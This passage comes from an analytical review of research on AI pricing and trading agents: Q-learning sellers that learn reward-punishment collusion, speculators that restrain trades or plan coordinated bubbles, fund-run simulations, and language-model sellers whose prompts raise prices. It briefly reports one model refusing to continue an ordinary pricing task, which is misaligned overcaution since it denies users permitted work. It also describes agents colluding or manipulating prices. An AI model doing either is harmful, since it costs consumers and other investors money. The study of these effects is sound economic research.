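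John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes instead emphasise how much a program learns from each round. Q-learning updates only the entry for the price it charged, but Asker and colleagues also tested programs that estimate what every other price would have earned. In the two-price example, such a program could charge 6 against a rival's 6 and immediately record that 4 would have earned 40. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, notes that these estimates make learning much faster but typically bring prices down to the competitive level.

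Calvano and colleagues' reply, *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious*, points out that Asker and colleagues' slower programs explored mechanically instead of at random, and argues that random exploration produces genuine collusion. This defends the original experiment but doesn't rebut the finding that programs given more information set low prices.

### Separating punishment from error

Making punishment impossible or irrelevant is one way to tell these explanations apart. If prices stay high anyway, something else must be keeping them up. When Calvano and colleagues removed the programs' memory, the profit gain almost disappeared. They also made the programs less patient, and at a discount factor of 0.35 the gain was only 0.16. Up to 0.12 of that could arise because the exact competitive price is not among the 15 options. Programs in this experiment therefore need both memory and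 patience to keep prices high, which counts against synchronised mistakes as the main cause.

A stricter test is to calculate the best reply to the rival's final rule. Without the prospect of punishment, a price far above the competitive level is never a best reply, because undercutting earns more. So if a program charges such a price and could not earn more by doing anything else, the rival's rule must be deterring it from undercutting.

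In the closely studied setting, both programs were playing a best reply in about half of the runs. The average profit gain in those runs was 0.85, the same as in the full set, so error cannot explain their high prices. Across all runs, the programs fell only about 0.2% short of their potential profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's trained programs fell much further short, so researchers need to repeat this test for each new algorithm.

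den Boer and colleagues are more sceptical. They reduce the market to two prices, the competitive one and the joint-profit one, so that each program has only 16 possible rules and they can check every pair. With a discount factor of 0.95 and no exploration, two kinds of collusive equilibrium exist. One is the familiar strategy of punishing an undercut with the low price forever. In the other, called *win-stay, lose-shift*, a seller charges the high price if both charged the same price last round, and otherwise charges the low one. A seller that undercuts under this rule earns an extra 0.030. Both then charge the low price for one round, which costs each of them 0.115, and go back to the high price.

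Of 1,000 runs, 41% ended with both programs using win-stay, lose-shift and about 2% with the permanent punishment. In another 4%, both always charged the low price. The remaining 53% ended with pairs of rules that were not equilibria, some of which still produced high prices. Den Boer and colleagues conclude that the programs do not collude systematically.

The two sets of results are closer than the dispute suggests, since about half of the runs in each end in equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues add that many of their other runs narrowly miss equilibrium because the exact best price lies between two of the available prices. Their programs seem to learn genuine tacit collusion often, though not reliably.

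### Why learning takes so long

Den Boer and colleagues also explain why Q-learning needs so many rounds. While a program still picks most of its prices at random, undercutting it has little effect on what it charges next, so it cannot deter rivals by punishing them. In the two-price market, win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium only when the programs explore less than about 29% of the time. Both programs must then happen to choose the high price together often enough for each to learn that doing so is profitable.

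A programmer could make exploration fade faster, but then the programs learn too little before it ends:

| β | Round at which win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium | Runs that end in a collusive equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1,230,860 | 55% |
| 0.00001 | 123,086 | 54% |
| 0.0001 | 12,309 | 46% |
| 0.001 | 1,231 | 16% |
| 0.01 | 123 | 1% |

The delay is a particular problem because the programs are meant to maximize discounted profits. At a discount factor of 0.95, a profit 100 rounds from now counts for only 0.6% as much as the same profit today. A seller that valued profits this way would gain practically nothing from collusion that begins after hundreds of thousands of rounds. The 2026 version of *Artificial Collusion* therefore calls the timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective.

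Real sellers are more patient than this. Frick calculates that even with a discount factor of 0.99 per half hour, a profit one year away would be worth about 10⁻⁷⁷ of the same profit today. A realistic discount factor is very close to 1, but Q-learning starts to fail there, and the profit gain in Calvano and colleagues' simulations falls.

Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the programs' rules take a long time to settle, but point out that prices begin to rise long before then and that millions of rounds can pass within days in financial markets.

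Den Boer and colleagues also object that the experiment is too favourable to collusion. Both sellers start at the same moment with the same settings and price list, and both use the same algorithm even though the first alternative pricing rule that den Boer and colleagues tried performs better. They argue that so much coordination suggests the sellers would first need an explicit cartel agreement. This is a strong argument against expecting identical Q-learning programs in real markets. It's weaker if many firms buy the same software from one supplier, since they might then end up with similar settings without agreeing to.

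### A faster algorithm

Frick tests whether *soft actor-critic*, a more modern algorithm, can learn to collude sooner. One of its two neural networks estimates the long-run value of any price in any situation, and the other chooses prices. When the algorithm learns that a price of 1.80 was profitable, its estimate for 1.79 changes as well, whereas Q-learning would have to try both. It can also explore less in situations where one price is clearly best. Frick's version maximises average profit per round, so it needs no discount factor during learning.

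Frick ran 100 contests of 50,000 rounds each in Calvano and colleagues' market. The final profit gain ranged from about 0.1 to 0.6 and averaged about 0.3. Sellers that picked prices uniformly at random from the allowed range would achieve a higher gain, 0.4.

Frick then forced each program in turn to undercut. This was unprofitable in 36% of tests, and in those cases the rival typically punished for one round before prices gradually recovered. (The paper's abstract describes the figure as a share of simulations, but the results count tests of individual programs, two per simulation.)

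Longer training did not clearly make deterrence more common. Undercutting was unprofitable in 41% of tests after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive, and in 29% after 30,000. The later cases are more interesting because some of the programs were by then deterring each other at higher prices.

When undercutting increased profit, the gain was usually small. Across all tests at the end of training, undercutting raised profit by a median of 0.003%, averaged over 100 rounds. Even if that gain all came in one round, it would be only about 0.3% of a single round's profit. Many programs that failed the test may have been close to passing it.

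Soft actor-critic learns roughly twenty times faster than Q-learning, but its 50,000 rounds would still take almost six years at one price change an hour. Frick also mentions that another algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, reached a profit gain above 0.8 in about 5,000 rounds, or seven months. It charged high prices whatever its rival did, so a competitor could have undercut it without being punished. In these simulations, the high prices that appeared much sooner therefore resulted from error rather than collusion.

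### Sellers that ignore their rivals

Many firms set prices more simply, by using past sales to estimate how demand depends on their own price and then charging the price that maximises estimated profit. Baek and colleagues study what happens when firms leave their rivals' prices out of the estimate.

In the two-seller market, seller 1's true demand is 12 − 2p₁ + p₂. Suppose its records show that whenever its own price was higher by 1, seller 2's price was higher by ρ on average. Seller 1 then estimates that raising its price by 1 costs 2 − ρ sales instead of 2, because it doesn't realise that its rival's higher prices were sending it customers. At a common price p, each seller sells 12 − p units. If both make the same mistake, they stop changing their prices when

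12 − p = (2 − ρ) × p, or p = 12/(3 − ρ).

If the two prices are uncorrelated, ρ is 0 and the sellers charge the competitive price of 4. If ρ is 0.5, they charge 4.8. If their prices have always moved together one for one, ρ is 1 and they charge 6, the joint-profit price.

This correlation can arise even when the sellers experiment independently. Suppose both start by trying random prices around 3. Each finds that a higher price would earn more, so both raise their prices. Their records now combine an early period when both charged low prices with a later one when both charged more. Each seller sees that its sales held up surprisingly well as its price rose, and raises its price again.

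Baek and colleagues prove that if the initial experiments are tiny and the sellers then continue for long enough, two sellers whose prices start around 3 end up at 6, while two that start around 5 stay there. More generally, prices end up above the competitive level if the sellers' initial average prices are similar and on the same side of that level. With two sellers, at least a quarter of all possible starting points meet this condition.

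Prices also rose in simulations that Baek and colleagues based on demand estimates for apartments in Greater Boston, with many different products and a realistic number of rounds. The programs did not punish, anticipate or even observe their rivals.

Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, study sellers that keep experimenting instead of stopping after an initial phase. Independent experiments weaken the misleading correlation, and if the sellers continue to experiment enough, prices converge to the competitive level. If the experiments shrink over time at the rate that would suit a monopolist, prices can end up anywhere from nearly competitive to nearly collusive.

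Ignoring rivals is also a poor strategy. Wu and Zeevi prove that when only some sellers include rivals' prices in their estimates, those sellers earn more in the long run than the others. Once every seller includes them, prices are competitive. This should limit the problem where sellers can easily look up each other's prices, as on most shopping websites, but it is less reassuring where firms cannot see what their rivals really charge or where nobody has noticed that the estimates are wrong.

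### Programs compared with people

High prices in simulations would be less worrying if human sellers in the same position also sustained them. Calvano and colleagues cite a survey of laboratory experiments by Jan Potters and Sigrid Suetens, which found that tacit collusion is frequent between two human sellers, rare among three and almost unknown among four or more. The programs' profit gains of 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four therefore look high. But in some newer experiments, groups of three or four people coordinated about as well as the programs.

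Comparing results from different markets is also risky. Werner's *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* avoids this by training programs much as Calvano and colleagues did and using human sellers as a baseline. In markets with three firms, the programs weakened competition if most firms used a program and the human sellers were inexperienced. The effect of a pricing program thus depends partly on who would otherwise set prices. The programs also get far more practice than any laboratory participant.

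### From the simulator to the market

If firms train their programs in a simulator first, it matters whether the programs can collude with rivals they have never met. To test this, Calvano and colleagues matched each trained program with a new partner. The profit gain immediately fell from 0.85 to about 0.2. With exploration switched off, the new pairs then settled in less than a tenth of the original time, at a gain somewhat below 0.85. Training in advance therefore shortens the learning phase but doesn't let programs collude from the first day.

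Real markets also change in ways that Calvano and colleagues did not simulate. For example, a seller whose costs fall may cut its price without trying to steal customers. A rival that cannot see those costs has to decide whether to punish the price cut, and Calvano and colleagues say it is unclear how well their programs would handle this.

The experiment proves that programs can learn a working reward-punishment strategy without communicating or being told to collude. The proof is possible because the researcher controls the simulation and can read both programs' complete rules, force a price cut and calculate whether the cut was profitable. The experiment does not measure how common such collusion is. Changing how the programs explore, how much they remember or what they learn from each round can lead them to compete or make mistakes instead of colluding.

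## Simulations of learning traders and investors

A trader who knows that an asset is underpriced can profit by buying it, but each purchase pushes the price closer to the asset's true value. If several traders know this, they earn more as a group when they all buy less. Buying little is the financial counterpart of charging a high price. Other investors are worse off, partly because prices then reflect less of what the informed traders know.

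### Two speculators and a market maker

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether Q-learning programs learn this kind of restraint. Their simulated market extends Albert Kyle's standard 1985 model. In each round a new asset trades, such as an option about to expire, and at the end of the round it pays its true value v, which averages 1.

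Two speculators know v in advance. Noise traders buy or sell random amounts for reasons unrelated to v, such as needing cash. Uninformed investors ignore news about v, buying when the price is below 1 and selling when it is above 1. A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, sets the price, and takes the other side of the remaining trades.

In the main version of the market, which has many uninformed investors, the price is approximately

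p = 1 + (x₁ + x₂ + u)/500,

where x₁ and x₂ are the speculators' orders and u is the noise traders' order.

Suppose v is 2 and u is 0. If the speculators compete, each buys 167 units, the price rises to 1.67, and each earns 55.6. If they acted as one firm, each would buy 125 units at a price of 1.5 and earn 62.5. But if one speculator buys 125 units, the other can earn 70.3 by buying 187.5, which leaves the first with 46.9. Each speculator is therefore tempted to place a larger order, just as each of the two sellers is tempted to cut its price. Even perfect collusion raises profits by only 12.5% over competition.

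Each program stores the asset's price and true value from the previous round. It needs both because a price of 1.6 is a sign of heavy buying if the asset was worth 1.5, but not if it was worth 2. It also receives the current value, then chooses among 15 order sizes. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each setting and stopped each run once neither program's rule had changed for a million rounds. The runs lasted between 20 million and 50 billion rounds.

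### Quiet markets: punishing suspicious prices

When noise traders' orders had a standard deviation of 0.1, they were tiny compared with the speculators' orders. In this setting, the programs reached an average profit gain of 0.75, earning about 10% more than under competition.

To find out why, Dou and colleagues added an unexpected noise order that moved the price in the same direction as overly aggressive trading would. The programs responded as they would under Green and Porter's trigger prices, only when the shock was large enough. A shock of 0.25% of a speculator's usual order had no effect on later trading, while shocks of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all made the programs trade more aggressively in the next round, by similar amounts. The response was weaker in the round after that.

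These shocks all pushed the price in one direction, so they don't show whether the programs would also "punish" a rival for trading too little, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's sellers did after a price increase. A second test is more convincing, because the profit gain fell to zero when Dou and colleagues removed the previous price from the programs' memory. The programs therefore need past prices to sustain their restraint.

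The programs learn the triggers in stages. At first, while both choose orders at random, large orders earn the most. Both programs then settle on large orders, which push prices close to the true value and leave little profit, so their estimates of what these orders earn fall. Eventually small orders look better after a round in which the price moved only moderately. If both programs then choose small orders, the price again moves only moderately, so small orders still look better in the next round. After a strong price movement, large orders still look best, and choosing them serves as the punishment.

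### Noisy markets: avoiding large orders after bad luck

With a standard deviation of 100, the noise traders' orders are about as large as the speculators'. A speculator can therefore infer little from the price about what the other did, so triggers no longer work. Yet the programs still earn more than they would under competition.

Suppose again that v is 2, and the noise traders happen to buy 100 units. This raises the price by 0.2, which costs a speculator 33 if it bought 167 units but only 25 if it bought 125. After a large loss, the program sharply lowers its estimate for that order and stops choosing it, so the estimate is rarely corrected. Good luck has no such lasting effect, because a program that overestimates an order keeps choosing it until further experience corrects the estimate. Luck affects the profits from large orders more, so the programs discard these orders too readily.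 Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

When Dou and colleagues forced one speculator to place a larger order in this market, that speculator earned more for that round and its rival did not react. The discount factor, which affects how well triggers work in quiet markets, also made little difference. Dou and colleagues still call the outcome collusive, because both speculators earn more than under competition and each could gain by trading more. Under the definition of tacit collusion used for sellers, however, the outcome is a shared mistake rather than collusion.

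The size of the effect should also be compared with the result of random choice. The programs can choose only orders from slightly below the joint-profit size to slightly above the competitive size, or about 121 to 171 units in the example. Two programs that picked at random from this range would have a profit gain of about 0.68. Averaged over all values of v, they would earn about 53 each per round, compared with 49 under competition and the 54 that the trained programs earned in the noisy market. Programs that had learned nothing would therefore look almost as collusive as the trained ones. This objection is weaker in the quiet market, where programs without a memory of past prices did learn to compete.

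Between these extremes, prices are too noisy for reliable triggers but not noisy enough to make the programs discard many large orders, and the profit gain is lowest. The study shows that collusion weakens in this middle range but does not disappear, although Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, summarises it as finding collusion when noise is low or high "but not in the middle".

Triggers also require many uninformed investors. When there are few, the market maker focuses on inferring v from the orders it receives. Speculators must then trade cautiously anyway to avoid revealing what they know, and noise dominates the price. In this market, Dou and colleagues found only the mistaken kind of restraint, whatever the level of noise.

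### Who loses, and what happens to prices

The speculators' profits come from different investors depending on the market:

| Noise (standard deviation) | Uninformed investors | Profit of each speculator | Result for uninformed investors | Result for noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Many | 54 | −108 | About 0 |
| 100 | Many | 54 | −88 | −20 |
| 250 | Many | 54.5 | +16 | −125 |
| 2 | Few | 0.54 | About 0 | −1.08 |

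When noise is extreme, the uninformed investors make money by buying when random selling has pushed the price too low and selling when random buying has pushed it too high. Collusion accounts for only a small part of the losses in the table. In the first row, the speculators would together earn about 98 even if they competed.

Prices also become less accurate. In the example with v at 2, a profit gain of 0.75 means each speculator buys about 146 units instead of 167. The price rises to 1.58 instead of 1.67, closing 58% of the gap to the true value instead of 67%. Dou and colleagues measure price informativeness by how much speculators' orders vary relative to noise traders' orders, and this measure falls by 23% in the example.

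A market is liquid here if the market maker has to absorb little of an additional noise order. Liquidity also falls as collusion increases, whether the collusion comes from triggers or mistakes. In the quiet market, increasing the number of speculators from four to nine reduces the profit gain and improves both liquidity and informativeness.

### Programs that plan a bubble

In this market each asset lasts a single round, so nobody can buy it to resell later at a higher price. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou 2026), by the same three economists, removes this limit. It describes a market with a few informed speculators; *positive-feedback traders*, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall; and arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but have limited means to do so.

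A simplified example shows how the speculators can profit. A share is worth 100, and each share bought or sold moves the price by 0.5.

1. Two speculators buy 10 shares each, which raises the price to 110.
2. The next day, positive-feedback traders buy 3 shares for every 1 that the price has risen. They buy 30 shares, which raises the price to 125 and uses up their money.
3. The speculators sell together at 115 and earn 50 each.
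4. The positive-feedback traders react to the fall by selling their 30 shares, and the price returns to 100.

If the positive-feedback traders bought only 2 shares for every 1 the price had risen, the price would peak at 120 and the speculators would sell at 110, the price they paid. If the feedback traders reacted even more weakly, the speculators would lose money. This fits Dou's finding that the programs settle on such schemes when feedback trading is strong. The programs can also run the scheme in reverse, by driving the price too low and then buying back.

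Goldstein calls the programs in the first study "reactive" because they only respond to earlier results. In the example, a speculator first pays 110 for a share worth 100, which makes sense only as part of a sequence of trades. A reactive program could in principle learn this, since its estimates include later profits, but it would have to try the whole sequence by chance many times while its rival happened to do the same. The programs in the second study have a planning module that predicts how today's trades will affect future conditions. In Goldstein's account, when an asset's value rises, they push the price above the new value and then gradually trade back towards it. The researchers built in the ability to plan but not the scheme itself, which the programs learned without communicating.

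Cooperation is harder to sustain here than in the first study. Once the price in the example has reached 125, each speculator would like to sell first. The first to sell gets 120. The positive-feedback traders respond to the fall in price by selling 15 shares, and the other speculator, selling at the same time as them, gets only 107.5 and makes a loss. A plan to sell together therefore stops being attractive once the bubble is large, which Dou calls *time inconsistency*. Punishment for abandoning the plan early is also weak, because without a large bubble the others have little to take away.

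The programs overcome both problems with what Dou calls "compounded price-trigger rules". Goldstein says these resemble the triggers in the first study but are more complex because they must sustain a whole path of prices.

Planning ahead doesn't have to destabilise a market. An abstract by the same three economists, in the programme of the Association of Financial Economists' *AI, Labor and Finance* (2026) session, describes a closely related model. Its learning programs could coordinate either to correct mispricing, which stabilises the market, or to ride a bubble and exit together, depending on the market. Speculators who can jointly profit from a wrong price have a reason to correct it when there are few positive-feedback traders to sell to.

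### Investors who can leave a fund

The speculators in these studies gain when others pay the wrong price. Investors in the same fund have a greater stake in one another's success, and they can all lose if too many expect the others to withdraw. Anand and colleagues' 2026 study for the European Central Bank compared Q-learning programs with language models in this situation.

Their fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can withdraw early. An investor who withdraws receives 1. To pay out 1, the fund must sell assets worth 1.25, because it has to sell in a hurry. If W investors withdraw, each one who stays receives

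2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W),

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the fund's investments do.

At θ = 0.6, an investor who stays receives 1.2 if everyone else stays and 0.79 if the other 29 withdraw. Either outcome is self-fulfilling if investors expect it. Whatever the others do, withdrawing is best when θ is below 0.5, and staying is best when it is above about 0.76.

The Q-learning programs played 500,000 rounds in each of 25 training runs. They consistently ended up all withdrawing if θ was below about 0.56 and all staying if it was higher. This threshold is the best rule for an investor who expects each of the others to decide by tossing a coin. The programs made no such assumption, but they began learning while the others were still choosing at random.

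### Learning to fear a safe fund

In a second version, θ is the probability that the fund succeeds. An investor who stays then receives

2 × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average payoffs are the same as before, so an investor who cares only about the average should behave in the same way. The Q-learning programs instead withdrew far too often, even where staying was better whatever the others did.

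Suppose θ is 0.8 and everyone stays. Staying is worth 1.6 on average, and a program that has learned this will stay. After a default it receives nothing, and with the study's learning rate of 0.1, its estimate falls to 1.44. After five defaults in a row, the estimate is 0.94, which is less than the certain payoff of 1 from withdrawing. The probability of such a run is only 1 in 3,125, but the programs play for a very long time. Once a program withdraws, it can get the good results that would correct its estimate only when it happens to explore.

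Anand and colleagues call this the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and then avoided cold ones too. A default also hits everyone who stayed, so many programs can become pessimistic at once. Each one that leaves then lowers the payoff for those that remain.

Several variations of the simulation support this explanation. When investors recovered 0.75 in a default instead of nothing, with the average payoff unchanged, they withdrew much less often. A lower learning rate delayed the mass withdrawals, and the slowest learners hardly withdrew at all within the simulated period. When the fund could run out of cash, investors kept withdrawing until θ was about 0.95, compared with about 0.85 before, even though withdrawing was now risky too.

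The same learning error made Dou and colleagues' speculators avoid large orders, which raised their profits because their restraint benefited both of them. In the fund, avoiding the risky choice leaves everyone worse off. The error can therefore look like collusion or a panic, depending on how one agent's caution affects the others.

### Language models that disagree

Anand and colleagues also gave the decision to 30 copies of DeepSeek's R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each copy received the same description of the fund and decided once, without training in the game.

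The models chose correctly when the best choice didn't depend on what the others did. In the cases in between, where it did, some stayed and some withdrew. The models that stayed predicted that the others would choose the outcome that was best for everyone. Those that withdrew did so because they predicted that the others would play safe, treated the others' two choices as equally likely, or guarded against the worst case.

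The models disagreed, even though they were set to give the least random answers possible, because they had no shared basis for predicting one outcome rather than the other. In the version with default risk, they calculated almost exactly how many withdrawals would make staying unprofitable, for example 20 at θ = 0.6, so misreading the payoffs does not explain the disagreement. Default risk itself made almost no difference to their choices because they compared average payoffs.

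The models' beliefs converged when Anand and colleagues stopped telling them the exact value of θ and instead gave each a private signal of it, with an error of up to 0.05 in either direction. At a true value of 0.55, all 30 now expected the others to withdraw if their signals were below some threshold. Fourteen stayed and 16 withdrew, because their signals differed. Across different values of θ, the models' withdrawals closely followed the prediction of a global game, but the Q-learning programs withdrew more than predicted when their signals were imprecise.

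Anand and colleagues argue that the models' earlier disagreement counts against the idea that they were repeating a known solution. Their argument is less convincing for the version with private signals, in which the models were told exactly how everyone's errors were distributed. Some of them explicitly recognised a global game, a standard problem in economics textbooks. Investors in a real panic don't receive such a description, and without it the models might not agree as easily.

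When everyone knew θ, the models withdrew less often if the prompt described the same payoffs without mentioning a fund or investors. Replacing the equations with a story in ordinary language made little difference. The study's account of the models' beliefs relies on a second language model's reading of their written reasoning, which may not fully reflect how they made their decisions.

### Programs that attack a currency

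In a run on a fund, leaving is the safe choice. In Yang's simulated currency attacks, by contrast, attacking is risky because it succeeds only if enough others join in. The caution that leads investors to pull out of a fund could therefore protect a currency by discouraging traders from attacking it.

Some of Yang's results fit this prediction. When the Q-learning programs had imprecise private information, they attacked less often than in equilibrium and missed profitable opportunities. Programs with a lower learning rate, which put less weight on each recent loss, attacked more often. In both studies, slower learning encouraged the risky choice, leading to fewer withdrawals in one and more attacks in the other.

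But the programs were sometimes less cautious than people. With imprecise information, human participants in earlier experiments attacked even less often than the programs did. The programs could also learn to attack together with no information about the payoff, whereas people in one comparable experiment, by Kim and Palfrey, coordinated on an attack only 12% of the time.

Public information made Yang's programs attack less often on average, but it also made their threshold vary more between training runs, so it would be harder to predict when they would attack. The programs could also learn to coordinate on irrelevant news, much like investors who all react to a meaningless rumour because they have learned that others do.

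### Bubbles among AI traders

Groups of AI traders can also produce unplanned bubbles. Devdiscourse's *AI traders replicate human bias and trigger market bubbles* describes a simulated market in which prices rose above the asset's true value early on and later collapsed, much as in laboratory markets with human traders. When buyers outnumbered sellers, prices rose in later periods, reinforcing the upward trend.

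The swings needed no outside shock, so the traders' own behaviour must have caused them. But excess demand raises prices in almost any market. A bubble also requires traders to keep buying after the price has passed the true value, either because they expect to sell to someone else in time or because they follow the trend. Dou's speculators expected to sell in time. If the traders in the simulated market only copied patterns of human trading, a bubble would not be evidence that they had anticipated other traders.

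Anand and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues, who found that a varied group of language-model investors produced price movements similar to those in real markets. As with the volatile payoffs in Galla and Farmer's games, the resemblance alone is weak evidence about the cause.

### Do the results carry over to real markets?

Experiments with people raise the problem of *external validity*, because participants may behave differently in a laboratory than elsewhere. Goldstein argues that this problem is "unlikely to arise" with AI agents, which have no information about whether they are in an experiment, and that the results are therefore "quite credible" for real markets. In slides on the same research, Goldstein (2026) says more cautiously that these experiments are "less subject" to the problem.

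A Q-learning program doesn't try harder when more money is at stake or behave better because a researcher is watching. Given the same inputs and random numbers, the same code will do the same thing anywhere. This is less true of language models, which can respond to how a task is presented, as Anand and colleagues' models did when the prompt no longer mentioned investing.

External validity also depends on whether the laboratory resembles the market, and using AI agents does not help with that. Goldstein acknowledges that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, so they cannot check whether the programs they simulate are the ones that firms deploy.

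The results depend heavily on the choice of program. Dou, Goldstein and Ji's reactive programs trade too little, while their planning programs create bubbles. In Anand and colleagues' fund, default risk causes Q-learning programs to withdraw en masse but has almost no effect on language models. Even the learning rate can determine whether mass withdrawals occur within the simulated period.

The data differ too. The speculators in the first study know each asset's true value exactly and trade for at least 20 million rounds in a market whose basic rules never change. At one round per second, the runs would last from about eight months to 1,600 years. Dou and colleagues reply that real firms also train their programs in simulated markets before using them. This makes the long training more realistic, but when Calvano and colleagues' trained sellers met unfamiliar partners, they at first lost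 most of their extra profit.

Real rivals may also use better algorithms. In an earlier version of their first study, Dou and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced programs could disrupt the restraint that comes from biased learning. They think speculators would avoid upgrading because it would start a race that left them all with little profit. But unless something deterred it, each speculator would still gain by upgrading first, just as each seller gains by undercutting first. Nothing deters it in the noisy market, because the rival program doesn't react to larger orders. Their argument is stronger if firms end up with similar programs for other reasons, such as building on the same underlying models.

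The same version of the study describes itself as "qualitative" and a "proof-of-concept demonstration", which fits the evidence better than Goldstein's claim. The exact profits and thresholds depend on details that nobody has matched to a real market. The tendency to abandon risky choices after bad luck is more likely to carry over to real markets, because it follows from a common way of learning and has similar effects in quite different simulations. But a firm can reduce this tendency by continuing to test the choices its program has abandoned, or by using recorded prices to estimate what those choices would have earned.

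## Experiments with language-model sellers

A Q-learning program starts with no information about markets, not even that a lower price attracts customers, so it needs long training in the market itself. *Language-model agents* can choose a plausible price in the first round because developers train the underlying models on texts that discuss competition, price wars and cartels. A firm can also state their goal in ordinary language instead of programming it. The need for long training is one of the main reasons to doubt that Q-learning sellers would collude in practice, and it does not apply to language-model agents.

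### Two sellers and two prompts

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran the experiment that most later ones build on. They first tested five models, each as the only seller in a market. Only OpenAI's GPT-4 found the most profitable price, and Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs. They then put two agents based on GPT-4 into Calvano and colleagues' market, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the price that maximizes joint profit is about 1.92.

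In each round, an agent receives a prompt with its goal, its cost per unit, a price ceiling and up to 100 rounds of history, which covers both sellers' prices but only its own sales and profits. The model has no memory between rounds, so it also writes notes, called plans and insights, that appear in its next prompt. When GPT-4 was the only seller, it found the best price in all 12 runs with these notes and in only 6 of 12 without them. The agents are not told the demand formula or that their rival is a program, and they cannot send messages.

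Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, referred to here as the profit prompt and the volume prompt. Both tell the agent to maximise long-run profit and to explore different strategies. The profit prompt adds that the agent should not do anything that undermines profitability, while the volume prompt adds that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They ran each prompt 21 times, with 300 rounds per run.

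In the last 50 rounds, prices were above the competitive level with both prompts. Agents with the volume prompt charged 1.69 on average, for a profit gain of 0.55. Agents with the profit prompt charged considerably more, in some runs more than the joint-profit price, and earned close to the maximum profit. At one price change an hour, 300 rounds take less than two weeks, while Q-learning programs need hundreds of thousands of rounds in the same market.

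When Fish and colleagues asked agents with no market history whether undercutting a competitor typically sells more, the agents said yes in 20 out of 20 trials with either prompt. The sentence added in the volume prompt must therefore have lowered prices by changing what the agents paid attention to, rather than by telling them something new. A firm could easily write either prompt without thinking of collusion.

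When the two sellers had different prompts, both still charged prices above the competitive level. The seller with the volume prompt charged less than its rival and earned more.

The result also holds for a much newer model, though less strongly. In February 2026, agents based on GPT-5.2 with the profit prompt charged 1.79 on average and had a profit gain of 0.43. If both sellers had charged 1.79 throughout, the profit gain would have been 0.89. Prices must therefore have varied a lot between runs, sellers or rounds, so the average price overstates how well the agents coordinated.

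Fish and colleagues also added a statement to the volume prompt that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. Prices barely changed, which they regard as surprising because impatience should weaken collusion. But even a seller with a discount factor of 0.99 prefers earlier profit, and in this market the threat of a permanent return to competition can sustain the joint-profit price with a discount factor as low as about 0.4. The agents may therefore have followed the instruction without having a reason to change their prices much.

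### Do the agents keep prices high to avoid price wars?

Of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, 239 mention a price war. Nearly all of these are about avoiding one, and agents with the profit prompt wrote more of them. This is only a correlation, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it chose its price.

To test how an agent's reasoning affected its prices, Fish and colleagues went back to an early round of a finished run, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence such as "Avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war", deleted its insights, and let it choose a price again. They did this 3,024 times with three different sentences. The agents' prices rose by 0.039 on average, or about 9% of the distance between the competitive and joint-profit prices.

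Deleting the insights could also have affected prices, but when Fish and colleagues did the same with sentences in favour of undercutting, prices fell by 0.038. Only the content of the sentences can explain why prices moved in opposite directions, so what the agents write influences what they charge.

The test shows that concern about price wars can raise prices, but not that it explains most of the increase. It covers only the next price an agent chose, and only in rounds 2 to 13, long before the rounds in which Fish and colleagues measured final prices. The effect is also small, and the agents rarely mentioned price wars.

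The evidence that the agents punish undercutting is weaker. In the later rounds, when one seller's price was lower by 0.10, its rival's next price was lower by about 0.01 with the profit prompt and by 0.002 with the volume prompt. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a reward-punishment strategy, but a seller maximizing only its current-round profit would also follow a price cut, because its most profitable price falls when its rival's does. In this market, it would respond to a cut of 0.10 by lowering its own price by about 0.04, more than the agents did. A better test would be to force an agent to undercut, as Calvano and colleagues did with Q-learning programs, and check whether this lowers its long-run profit.

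### Sellers with different goals or data

Two copies of the same model with the same prompt may coordinate unusually easily. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested what happens when sellers differ. Their agents used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, in the same market. The researchers ran each combination ten times and ended a run once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

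Two patient agents, whose prompts gave a discount factor of 0.95, charged 1.80, or 22% above the competitive price. Two agents with a discount factor of 0 charged the competitive price. These agents clearly responded to an explicit discount factor, unlike Fish and colleagues' agents, which were given only a vague preference for earlier profit.

When a patient agent faced one that valued only current profits (a discount factor of 0), prices were 10% above the competitive level. When both agents were patient but only one could see its rival's past prices, prices were 7% above that level. Keppo and colleagues conclude that such differences between agents weaken collusion, as their theoretical model predicts, because the threat of punishment is less effective in both cases.

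However, their model doesn't explain the remaining 10%, because it predicts no collusion if one seller has a discount factor of 0. Price leadership does explain it. If a patient seller expects its rival to make the most profitable reply each round, its best price in this market is about 1.64. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent settled at 1.65. The short-sighted agent charged 1.60 when its best reply was 1.55, but this mistake cost it less than 1% of its profit. Unequal patience may therefore have led to price leadership instead of collusion. Price leadership raises prices less than collusion does, but it doesn't depend on threats.

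Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion weakens as the number of sellers grows. They report prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five, but they measure all three increases from 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Additional sellers lower the competitive price and raise the joint-profit price. The table therefore uses the competitive price for each number of sellers, calculated from the same demand formula.

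| Sellers | Competitive price | Joint-profit price | Price charged | Increase over competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 46% |
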